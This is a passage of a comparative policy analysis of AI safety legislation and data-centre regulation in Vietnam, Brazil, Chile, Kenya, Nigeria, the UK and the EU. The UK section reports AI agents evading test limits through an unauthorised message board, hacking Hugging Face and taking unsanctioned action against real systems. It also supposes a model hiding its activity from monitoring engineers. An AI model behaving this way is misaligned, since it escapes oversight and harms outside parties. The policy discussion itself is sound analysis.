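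Delegation can also narrow a duty. Vietnam's statute describes high-risk systems broadly enough to include a general-purpose assistant that could cause significant harm to life or national security. The later decree and list reduce the category to 46 descriptions in six sectors. This gives companies certainty, but it leaves out systems that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The National Assembly never voted for that omission. It came from the decree and the list, which attract less public attention than a bill.

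Ministers could correct the omission in the same way, by adding an entry to the list. Covering standalone models, which aren't part of any system, would be harder. Ministers would have to change Decree 142, and the AI law's own classification and high-risk duties also refer to systems. A Vietnamese court might find that a decree imposing those duties on standalone models went beyond the statute. The Korean ministry's draft on reporting accidents is open to the same objection.

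The wording of the statute matters more when legislators plan to delegate. If the statute names the companies responsible and covers the models they train, ministers can update the tests for years. A minimum duty that applies until the detailed rules arrive also limits the damage from delay. Under one such provision in Vietnam's AI law, officials can halt dangerous systems during the transition period without waiting for the fines.

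## Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria: safety duties that remain in bills

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws but left much of the detail for later. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place demanding duties on providers, but none of the four had become law by 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset. Kenya's bill has since run into serious trouble.

All four bills would make providers assess risks and evaluate their systems. Schwab and colleagues also write that the bills would require reporting of serious incidents, but their own records list this duty only for Brazil's bill.

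### What the bills would require of providers

Kenya's bill has the harshest personal penalties. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) explains that an independent AI Commissioner would sort systems into four risk classes. The high-risk class covers critical sectors such as healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security and employment. Before deployment, providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights, and act to reduce them. They would also have to keep datasets and documentation, and make the systems robust and secure against cyberattack. For critical decisions, a qualified person would have to be able to override the system.

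Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the assessment could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew about a company's offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) also mentions fines based on annual turnover, but Parliament's digest lists only fixed maximums.

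The assessment duty does well on the duty test because it specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, when the assessment is due and what happens to anyone who skips it. But it lacks a standard, since the Commissioner would write the risk management guidelines and a minister would set the detailed criteria for each risk class. Kenya could therefore end up in Vietnam's position, with a strict statute and no list of the systems it covers.

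The Kenyan duty may also not reach the companies that train models. It applies to both providers and deployers, but the digest describes the offence as deploying a high-risk system without an assessment. If a Kenyan bank built a lending tool on an American company's model, the bank would be the obvious defendant. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* quotes a definition of provider that covers anyone who develops AI, so the American company might still count as one. If so, the Commissioner could demand information from the company or send it an enforcement notice.

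Brazil's PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights and sets different rules for each level, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The version the Senate passed allows fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation, which would matter far more to a large company than Kenya's fines.

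The Chilean government sent its bill to Congress on 7 May 2024. The accompanying message, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), defines AI as machine-based systems that infer predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from input. This definition covers both a frontier model and a music app, but the duties depend on what a system is for. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024) describes four risk levels based on use, and contrasts an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that recommends songs. A new data-protection agency would impose the penalties, which in the 2024 text went up to 20,000 monthly tax units, an inflation-linked amount worth about $1.5 million.

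In the Chilean bill, Schwab and colleagues found four mandatory evaluation provisions, which bind both providers and deployers, but no duty to report incidents.

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of 2025 covers AI alongside other rules on digital government and business. It would impose assessment duties on providers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. A minister would publish an annual report on compliance and on AI's effects in different sectors. The bill contains no prohibitions on general-purpose AI and no duty to report incidents.

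Another weakness of the Chilean and Nigerian bills is that neither would require a provider to send its risk assessment to a named authority. A company could discover a dangerous capability, write it up as the law required, and keep the document to itself.

### What has held the bills up

Brazil's bill has advanced furthest. One chamber, the Senate, approved it on 10 December 2024 after a negotiated compromise. Senators had disagreed over passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and counter disinformation. Brasil de Fato reports that Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, removed some passages so that the bill could clear committee on 5 December.

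The bill then slowed down. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). In April, the Chamber's president created a special committee with 33 full members (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

By May 2026 deputies also had a companion government bill that would create a national system for regulating and governing AI. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) expected the main bill to return to the Chamber's agenda, but warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable might make them less so. Deputies now have to decide what companies must do and which institutions will supervise them.

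Chile's bill also passed one chamber. CADE Project's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the Chamber of Deputies approved a text merging the government's proposal with one from members of parliament. In December 2025, two law professors and a mathematician at the Catholic University of Chile criticised tensions and limitations in the bill's design (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025, *Ley de inteligencia artificial*).

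Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected the bill to go no further in its present form. One said that the government's substitute text closely followed the EU's AI Act and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at the hearings. Both pointed out that the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Its prospects therefore look worse than those of Brazil's bill.

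Nigeria's bill seemed close to passing in the summer of 2026. On 9 July, THISDAY published *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), but three weeks later Schwab and colleagues still listed the bill as in committee.

A Senate committee is the obstacle to Kenya's AI bill. Senator Karen Nyamu introduced the bill to fill gaps in laws such as the Data Protection Act (Nyarangi, 2026, *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*). It had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and was still awaiting its second in August, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on Mzalendo's parliamentary bill tracker. In October the committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill because of its heavy penalties and compliance rules. On 4 December *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead,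 2026) reported a recommendation that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy.

The committee had a point about the penalties. Ngugi explains that Kenya's AI sector consists mostly of startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education, with little money for lawyers. Under the bill, failing to assess how a system would affect jobs carries the same maximum sentence as operating a banned system. The law firm Bowmans asks in *Kenya* (2026) whether the bill came too soon, and notes that it would apply to any business operating AI systems in the country. A University of Nairobi analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), adds that the bill puts new regulation on top of existing law without explaining how the two fit together.

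These are good reasons to amend the bill. Senators could cut the prison terms, exempt small firms and keep the assessment duty for large providers. Waiting for a policy also delays that duty, even though the committee mainly worried about startups that don't train frontier models.

### What Brazil already has in force

Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have no binding provisions on general-purpose AI in the four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, though general laws such as Kenya's Data Protection Act apply. Brazil has eighteen such provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU. They come from three instruments, one each in criminal, electoral and judicial law. The electoral instrument, a 2026 resolution, binds people who distribute synthetic campaign material, not the developer of the model that made it.

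The judicial one, Resolution 615 of 2025, is the most complete. It comes from the National Council of Justice, the constitutional body that governs Brazil's courts, and it is the only sector-specific instrument in the sample to cover all four areas. Here is its reporting rule beside Article 42 of the AI bill:

| Question | Resolution 615, in force | Article 42 of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Courts | Providers, among others |
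| What triggers the duty? | An adverse event involving generative AI in the judiciary | A serious incident |
| What must they do? | Report it to another public body | Report it to an authority |
| By when? | Within 72 hours | A period that a sector authority has yet to set |
| What follows if they do not? | Corrective action | The bill's general penalties |

Resolution 615 addresses every question, but it applies only inside the courts. If a chatbot invented a precedent and a judge relied on it, the court would presumably have to report the event within three days, but the company that trained the model would have no such duty. The resolution wouldn't apply if the same model recommended a dangerous dose to a hospital.

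Schwab and colleagues object that a state reporting to itself creates a record without outside accountability. The objection seems a little harsh, because the body that supervises the courts is separate from the court that made the mistake and can require a correction. The resolution also requires audits of courts' AI impact assessments. The resolution could influence suppliers indirectly if courts stopped buying a system that kept failing, much as Japan's purchasing rules influence companies that sell to ministries.

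Brazil's government acted faster on data centres than Congress did on models. In September 2025 it created a tax regime called Redata through a provisional measure, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. The regime suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to use renewable or clean electricity, meet a limit on water use, offer at least 10 percent of their capacity to the domestic market and invest in research in Brazil. These conditions were binding for at least a time, but none of them concerns what the models in the data centres can do, and the proposed duties on model developers were still in a bill.

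### Whether a country without a frontier developer should regulate models

These bills face a more basic objection than the one about startups. None of the four countries has a frontier developer, and Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that such countries have little power over how American and Chinese companies build their models.

Leicht's main evidence is the EU's AI Act, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. Leicht doubts that the EU could ever enforce a rule that seriously bothered a frontier developer, since the company could use its economic weight and turn to the US administration for help. If the EU couldn't enforce such a rule, Kenya or Chile would be even less able to.

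Leicht also thinks the best time for governments to use their consumer markets to influence foreign AI companies has passed. This is easiest when few politicians are paying attention, as was the case when the EU regulated data protection. By the time AI rules arrived, leaders everywhere considered the technology strategically important, and Washington was watching for foreign rules on American companies.

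Leicht sees drawbacks to trying anyway. A country would use scarce bargaining power on frontier rules that mostly benefit the rest of the world, and American opponents of regulation could dismiss safety as a foreign import.

Leicht wants these governments to concentrate on deployment instead. They could build defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, and prepare for the possibility that income moves from local workers to American laboratories they can't tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with Reed, Leicht went further and proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That would give the members real leverage, but Kenya and Nigeria seem unlikely to pay a meaningful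 share.

The case for putting duties on providers is that deployers can't check for the dangerous capabilities a model acquires in training. A Nairobi clinic can check whether a diagnostic assistant gives sensible answers about malaria, but it has no practical way to find out whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen, and no reason to look. African governments also have reason to write their own rules, since no African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on the subject.

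Whether foreign companies would comply depends largely on how much they want the market. *Middle powers in AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that countries could make access conditional on strict safety rules, provided that developers can reasonably meet them. It predicts that this would work better if several countries acted together. Leicht replies that a market-entry rule is a rule on development if a company has to change how it builds models to meet it. His reply assumes that market access can lead companies to make such changes, which leaves only the political doubt about whether a government would hold out under pressure. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht concedes that regulation across many countries would provide some leverage, though he is discussing attempts to slow AI down.

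Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views of how far such leverage reaches. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full safety documents only where the law requires them, so strict rules in one country do little for others. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would be expensive, so the strictest version becomes the global one.

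Both can be right because they concern different duties. Reporting an accident or handing over existing test results costs a frontier developer very little, so even a medium-sized market might be able to require it. Retraining a model or delaying its release is far more expensive. A developer might well leave Kenya to avoid that expense, but would be more reluctant to leave Brazil, which has more than 200 million people. Leicht's argument is much stronger against duties that would change how companies train models than against duties to tell a government what the companies already know.

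The four bills would also do less to regulate models than this debate implies. Kenya's bill classifies systems as high-risk largely by sector and Chile's by use. Much of what they would regulate is therefore deployment, where Leicht wants governments to concentrate. Schwab and colleagues similarly note that most of the enacted rules in their full sample already apply to deployment, public purchasing, online platforms and financial firms.

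### Smaller industries and stricter drafts

Schwab and colleagues note that these countries drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample, while several with more developed AI industries chose voluntary approaches. One possible explanation is that a government with few AI companies hears fewer objections from them and has less to lose. The researchers leave open whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to propose stricter rules, and there are several reasons not to treat the pattern as a general rule.

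The sample isn't random, and it doesn't include the United States or China, which have the two largest AI industries. The researchers rank Brazil 12th of 19 countries, Chile 14th, Nigeria 17th and Kenya last, but the ranking is a poor measure of industry size because it combines the economy, defence, computing and natural resources, diplomacy, democracy and participation in international AI governance.

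Other countries near the bottom of the ranking don't fit the pattern. South Africa, in 16th place, has no rules on general-purpose AI in the four areas and withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Peru, in 18th, has only prohibitions. The EU and South Korea have much larger AI industries than any of the four countries and have enacted binding duties for providers.

The comparison is also between drafts and laws in force. A senator can propose prison terms without persuading a majority, and companies often save their strongest objections until a bill might pass. Kenya's bill lost its chance of passing once a committee examined its effect on local startups. The drafters may also have started from the same text, since the Kenyan and Chilean bills both borrow from the EU's AI Act. If so, their strictness may reflect what was available to copy more than the size of the local industry.

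## United Kingdom: regulated data centres and a model evaluator without legal powers

The UK government has gone much further in regulating data centres than in regulating the AI models they run. A bill before Parliament would make data-centre operators manage their security risks and report serious incidents within a day, or face fines in the millions. For the most capable models, the country relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that can test them only if their developers agree and has no power to act on the results.

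### Data centres as an essential service

In 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status they share with energy and water. The designation did not itself give operators enforceable duties. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would do so by making data centres an essential service under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the UK's only cross-sector cybersecurity rules.

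To explain why the bill is needed, a UK government factsheet cites an outage that disrupted patient care at a hospital trust and cost it £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. It adds that 28 percent of UK businesses, and 62 percent of large ones, rely on data-centre services. *Data centres* (Dalton, Tirmizi and Wah, 2026) gives the more recent example of the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which disrupted banks, government websites and messaging platforms at the same time. These are good reasons to regulate data centres whether or not they run AI.

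The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. MPs finished with it in mid-June, and it went to the House of Lords on 17 June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Peers still had amendments to debate in late October. The duties would not take effect immediately on Royal Assent, the last step in making a statute. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that ministers would bring them into force later through secondary legislation and write codes of practice, which gives operators time to prepare.

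### The duty test applied to sites and models

On paper, the data-centre regime answers all five questions of the duty test. This table sets the bill's main duties, as Dalton and colleagues describe them, beside the arrangements for frontier models:

| Question | Data centres, under the bill | Frontier models, under AISI's arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Data-centre operators | Nobody; developers choose whether to take part |
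| What triggers the duty? | Operating a data centre; for reports, an incident that has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on operations | No legal trigger |
| What must they do, and to what standard? | Take appropriate technical and organisational measures against risks; notify the regulator, Ofcom, of incidents | Nothing; the institute tests models and suggests improvements |
| By when? | First notice within 24 hours, full notice within 72 hours | No deadline |
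| What follows if they do not? | Fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of global turnover, whichever is greater | No legal consequence |

"Appropriate" is an open standard, but a code of practice would spell out which measures it requires, and ministers could update the code without a new statute. Ministers could also direct operators to take specific steps to prevent a cyber incident.

Suppose a company trains a frontier model at a British data centre. If an intruder shuts down the servers, or a cooling failure takes the site offline, the operator has to notify Ofcom within 24 hours. But if the model learns to hide its activity from the engineers monitoring it while the site keeps running normally, the operator has no incident to report. The operator probably wouldn't know, because many data centres serve outside customers and have no reason to study what those customers' models do. The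 company training the model might know, but the bill as introduced doesn't require it to tell anyone.

A thief can copy a model's weights without interrupting the service, so whether the operator must report the theft would depend on what the rules count as a significant impact. The duty to manage risks would apply either way, so the bill could reduce the danger of weight theft, which is a safety concern.

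Other British policy on data centres has less to do with how models behave. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for MPs, covers planning permission, electricity, water and resilience. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted 255 to 77 in June to reject an amendment to the cyber bill that would have made the government publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology.

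The bill was criticised in written evidence to the UK Parliament for not explicitly addressing the cybersecurity risks AI introduces. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the bill's reporting criteria were adequate for new kinds of failure in autonomous systems that run critical infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records.

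### An institute that tests by agreement

The government founded AISI in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), says the institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models. It works with AI companies to assess their safeguards and suggest mitigations, as Narayan explained in an answer that Parallel Parliament republishes, but companies can decline the suggestions.

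A company can also refuse to have its model tested, and the institute has no legal way to obtain the model if it does. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the King's gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. They seem to have gone well, since the institute's scientists were by then evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

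*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also does not settle what happens when the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, and under present law the developer decides.

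The government once intended to change this. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it told an earlier committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation, would consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would give the institute a statutory footing. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it might not have included a power to compel them. In October 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the consultation had reportedly been delayed again and that it expected the bill to be too narrow to do much about systems such as ChatGPT. In November 2026 the business committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

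### The July 2026 tests and what followed

In July 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people while it was testing their capabilities. According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Two frontier developers published accounts of similar behaviour that month.

In one incident that month, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through a message board they weren't supposed to use, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister for an update on the incident.

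These events show the value of a public body that can test models and publish its findings. They also show that developers have to do little in response, because the institute could not order them to repair the agents or keep them off the market.

On 12 October Narayan announced that officials were planning how the government should react when AI agents cause serious harm. The minister was also considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against AI-related cyber and loss-of-control risks, for instance through near-miss reporting. The statement does not mention the nineteen events, so it is hard to tell how much the institute's findings contributed. Most of the work announced was for government to do, such as making more use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in departments' own software.

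### The late amendment on AI

A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as much stronger. On this account, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. It would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service and come under the bill's rules.

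If Smith is right about its scope, the clause would give the UK its first legal way to impose a safety duty on the companies that train models. As in Vietnam, the duty would depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. The clause also might not cover models that no essential service uses, such as a chatbot that is popular with the public but not used in power stations or hospitals.

Smith mainly objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving one day, 26 October, as the only real chance to examine them. This criticism of the procedure is fair. The problem arose because the government failed to bring forward the separate bill it had promised, which would have had its own debates and committee stages.

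### Twelve binding provisions and no duty on model providers

The cyber bill isn't yet in force, so any current duties come from other laws. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding UK provisions on general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None of them applies to anyone simply for providing a model.

A company that trains a model may have duties under these acts, but these come from something else it does, such as running an online service or committing an offence. If it offers its model to the British public as a chatbot, online safety law may make it responsible for some of what the chatbot produces. If it licenses the model to another firm that runs the chatbot, that firm is more likely to be responsible. The acts do not require the company that trained the model to check it for dangerous capabilities in either case.

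The twelve provisions make up about a seventh of all binding provisions in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. A simple count would therefore make the UK look fairly strict, even though a frontier developer has no more duty to test its model there than in Japan.

The same mismatch appeared in the Commons on 20 May 2026, when, according to Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough when scientists were comparing the risks of advanced AI to nuclear and biological threats. The minister cited existing rules on AI at the point of use, and then new powers under the Crime and Policing Act to regulate chatbots that earlier rules had missed. Rules on chatbots could do a lot to protect children, but they would hardly help anyone find out whether a model can escape its operators' control.

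### Whether existing regulators are enough

Narayan made the government's case for this approach in April, arguing that because AI is a general-purpose technology, regulators should deal with nearly all AI systems where people use them. The government has promised to help regulators improve their capabilities.

Leaving AI to existing regulators makes sense for most products. A medical regulator knows how much error doctors can tolerate in a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator knows what a bank owes its customers. A single AI regulator would have to learn both subjects, and its rules might overlap with theirs. Existing regulators also have powers and staff, whereas a new body could take years to set up.

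At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that they needed closer cooperation and more funding.

More funding would not solve the problem for frontier models, though, because the UK's sector rules, like Japan's, don't apply to a company that is still developing a model. Narayan referred to "the vast majority" of systems, which leaves room for exceptions, and the government had previously accepted that the most powerful models were one. The argument for relying on existing regulators is a good reason not to write an AI rulebook for every sector, but it doesn't explain why the government never introduced the rules it had promised for frontier developers.

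### The human rights committee's report

The most detailed challenge to the government's approach in 2026 came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September, followed an inquiry that began in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

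The committee found that many existing laws may apply to AI but that together they are "patchy and confused". Several regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, and the gaps can leave people without redress. The committee also objected that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems" and that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

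One of the committee's examples is AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. An employer that buys such a tool probably can't inspect how the developer trained it. If the contract passes liability to the employer, the employer is liable for defects that only the developer could have found. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

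The human rights committee called for a dedicated AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator with strong sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers and ban systems that infer people's emotions. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports the finding that no UK regulator can test an AI system before release or stop the release if the risks are unacceptable.

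The committee's evidence is stronger on rights than on the dangers of frontier models. Its summary concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies, with examples such as the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. In it, the committee also credits the government with important steps on national security risks. Parliament could pass the kind of bill the committee describes, with strict rules on profiling, without requiring anyone to check whether a model could help build a weapon. The committee's reasoning about responsibility still applies to frontier safety, because dangerous capabilities, too, are visible to developers but not to deployers.

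The business committee's November report deals with those capabilities more directly. It lists ten gaps, including that the UK has no legal powers over model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

The government had two months, until mid-November, to answer the human rights committee, but it does not appear to have published a reply by early December. In a statement in October, four weeks after the committee reported, Narayan announced neither a dedicated AI bill nor a new regulator, but accepted one of the committee's premises, that the country cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products.

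### Whether testing capacity should come first

The other argument for waiting is that a government must understand models to regulate them well. Narayan describes AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. A testing standard written by Parliament in 2023 would probably have been poor, and developers might now be spending their time on tests that reveal little. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, several peers praised the institute and the minister heartily agreed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

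Voluntary testing may also help the UK stay on good terms with developers, which matters because the country depends on foreign models, including for the government's own defences. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Smith fears that more regulation would delay access, and cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU.

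Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. The UK's 7 percent arose without any binding safety duty on frontier developers, so something else must explain it. The EU's stricter AI rules explain at most the difference of four percentage points, and other European laws could explain part of that.

A bigger problem with waiting is that voluntary access is least dependable for the models that most need testing, because a developer that expects an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to refuse a test or postpone it until after release. The institute can download and test open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese developers, without asking. But by then anyone else can download them too, and the release can't be undone if the result is bad.

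The capacity argument also applies to some duties much more than to others. Setting a pass mark for a test of dangerous capabilities takes expertise that even AISI may not have yet, whereas receiving a report that an agent has broken into somebody's computer takes an email address and a few people who can understand the report. The government accepted this distinction for data centres, where the bill fixes the 24-hour and 72-hour notices and leaves the finer technical standards to later codes, despite written evidence warning that the regulatory capacity needed had been underestimated. AISI has been testing models since 2023, so requiring developers to report serious incidents would take less expertise from the state than the government already expects of Ofcom.

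## European Union: an infrastructure proposal beside the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has placed safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models since August 2025. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* to get more data centres built and make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud companies. The proposal would set no safety condition on the models that companies train in those data centres. The Commission argues that the AI Act already deals with safety. Its argument is stronger than that of Japan or the United Kingdom, which relied on existing laws that don't apply to a company while it develops a model.

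The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the file. On 18 November 2026, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. Several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about losing access to the cloud market. Members of Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). These arguments concern who supplies the computing, not what the models can do.

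### Faster permits and strategic projects

Three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the European Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. No article contains this target, so a government couldn't break the law by missing it.

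The articles are mainly about speeding up data centre construction. Any member state where companies are adding capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law's entry into force. Authorities would assess the whole zone in advance and issue a baseline permit for it, so each data centre would need only the permits that the baseline doesn't cover. Authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on a complete application. Any sustainability requirements they set would have to use the EU's existing indicators for data centres.

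The Commission could also designate individual data centres as strategic projects, which would make them eligible for public support. A project would have to meet two of five criteria:

- It supports essential public services, such as healthcare or research.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
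- It relieves a major shortage of computing capacity and helps the local economy.

The full wording mentions safety twice, once for public safety services and once for the grid. A data centre with European chips and an innovative cooling system could therefore qualify regardless of which models its customers trained there. The Commission could withdraw the designation if the project stopped meeting the criteria or had supplied incorrect information, but not because a model trained there was dangerous.

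### Sovereignty levels and public purchasing

The most detailed duties in the proposal concern sovereignty, meaning Europe's control over the services it depends on. Cloud companies that want to sell to public bodies would need recognition at one of four levels. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) summarises them:

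| Level | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company is established in the EU and keeps customer data there | The company itself |
| 2 | Staff and infrastructure are in the EU, with safeguards against foreign interference | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens, and no foreign country or company controls the provider, with exceptions for approved countries | An independent auditor |
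| 4 | The provider has no foreign control and has effective control over critical software | An independent auditor |

Governments would have to identify which of their activities matter for public order, in areas such as defence, justice and healthcare, and buy only services at levels 2 to 4 for those activities. Level 1 would be enough for everything else. A public buyer could depart from these rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

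This part of the Commission's proposal would do well on the duty test because its duties are enforceable. An audited provider would have to undergo a yearly review and report any change that might affect its recognition "as soon as possible". National authorities could inspect its premises and fine it.

But even an audit for the highest level would reveal little about the safety of an AI model. It would not show, for example, whether a chatbot can help someone write malicious code. If a ministry rents a chatbot over the internet, delivering it counts as a cloud service, but a recital (an introductory passage that explains the articles) excludes the AI system and its underlying model from the definition. An auditor would look at who owns the provider, where its staff and data are, and which software it depends on. From level 2 up, the auditor would also check that nobody uses data from the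 service to train a foreign company's AI.

The purchasing rules similarly would not require public bodies to reward safety. When buying innovative cloud services or AI systems, these bodies would have to give bidders credit for contributing to European industry, and a recital suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this. They could choose to award points for good safety tests as well.

### How the proposal treats frontier AI

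The proposal takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act and adds its own definitions of AI agents and frontier AI. It defines frontier AI, without a compute threshold, as models, or systems built on them, that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art".

Under the proposal, the Commission could recognise a project as a "frontier AI priority project" if it was pioneering, involved at least three member states, and those states pooled computing time for it. The EU would then at least match their contribution, as far as its supercomputers had capacity. A European developer would therefore want to argue that its model is state-of-the-art, whereas a Korean developer gains by arguing that its model no longer is. None of the criteria requires the project to evaluate its model or show that people can stop it.

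The annex says such projects should build multimodal models with better reasoning and "agentic capabilities". That item doesn't mention safety, although the next one calls for robots and other physical AI that operate "autonomously and safely".

Some passages come close to model safety. One recital links Europe's capacity to develop and govern frontier AI to EU values and safety standards. Another calls for rigorous ways of testing AI agents "to minimise unintended autonomous behaviour", which is a central safety concern. The matching Article 4 has the EU's research programme "facilitate the development" of test methods for agents. This could produce useful tests, but no company would have to run them.

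### The case for two separate laws

The European Commission briefly explains the omission in the memorandum. It argues that the AI Act already gives people's health, safety and fundamental rights strong protection but doesn't cover sovereignty, which the new law would cover.

There are good reasons to leave model safety out of a law on data centres. An official who approves buildings and power connections has no way to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. Many data centres also rent out their servers, so the models running there may change several times during the life of a permit. If safety rules applied only to data centres in the EU, a company could avoid them by training elsewhere and selling the finished model to Europeans. The AI Act prevents this by applying to models that companies place on the EU market, wherever they trained them. A second set of safety rules could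 also contradict the AI Act.

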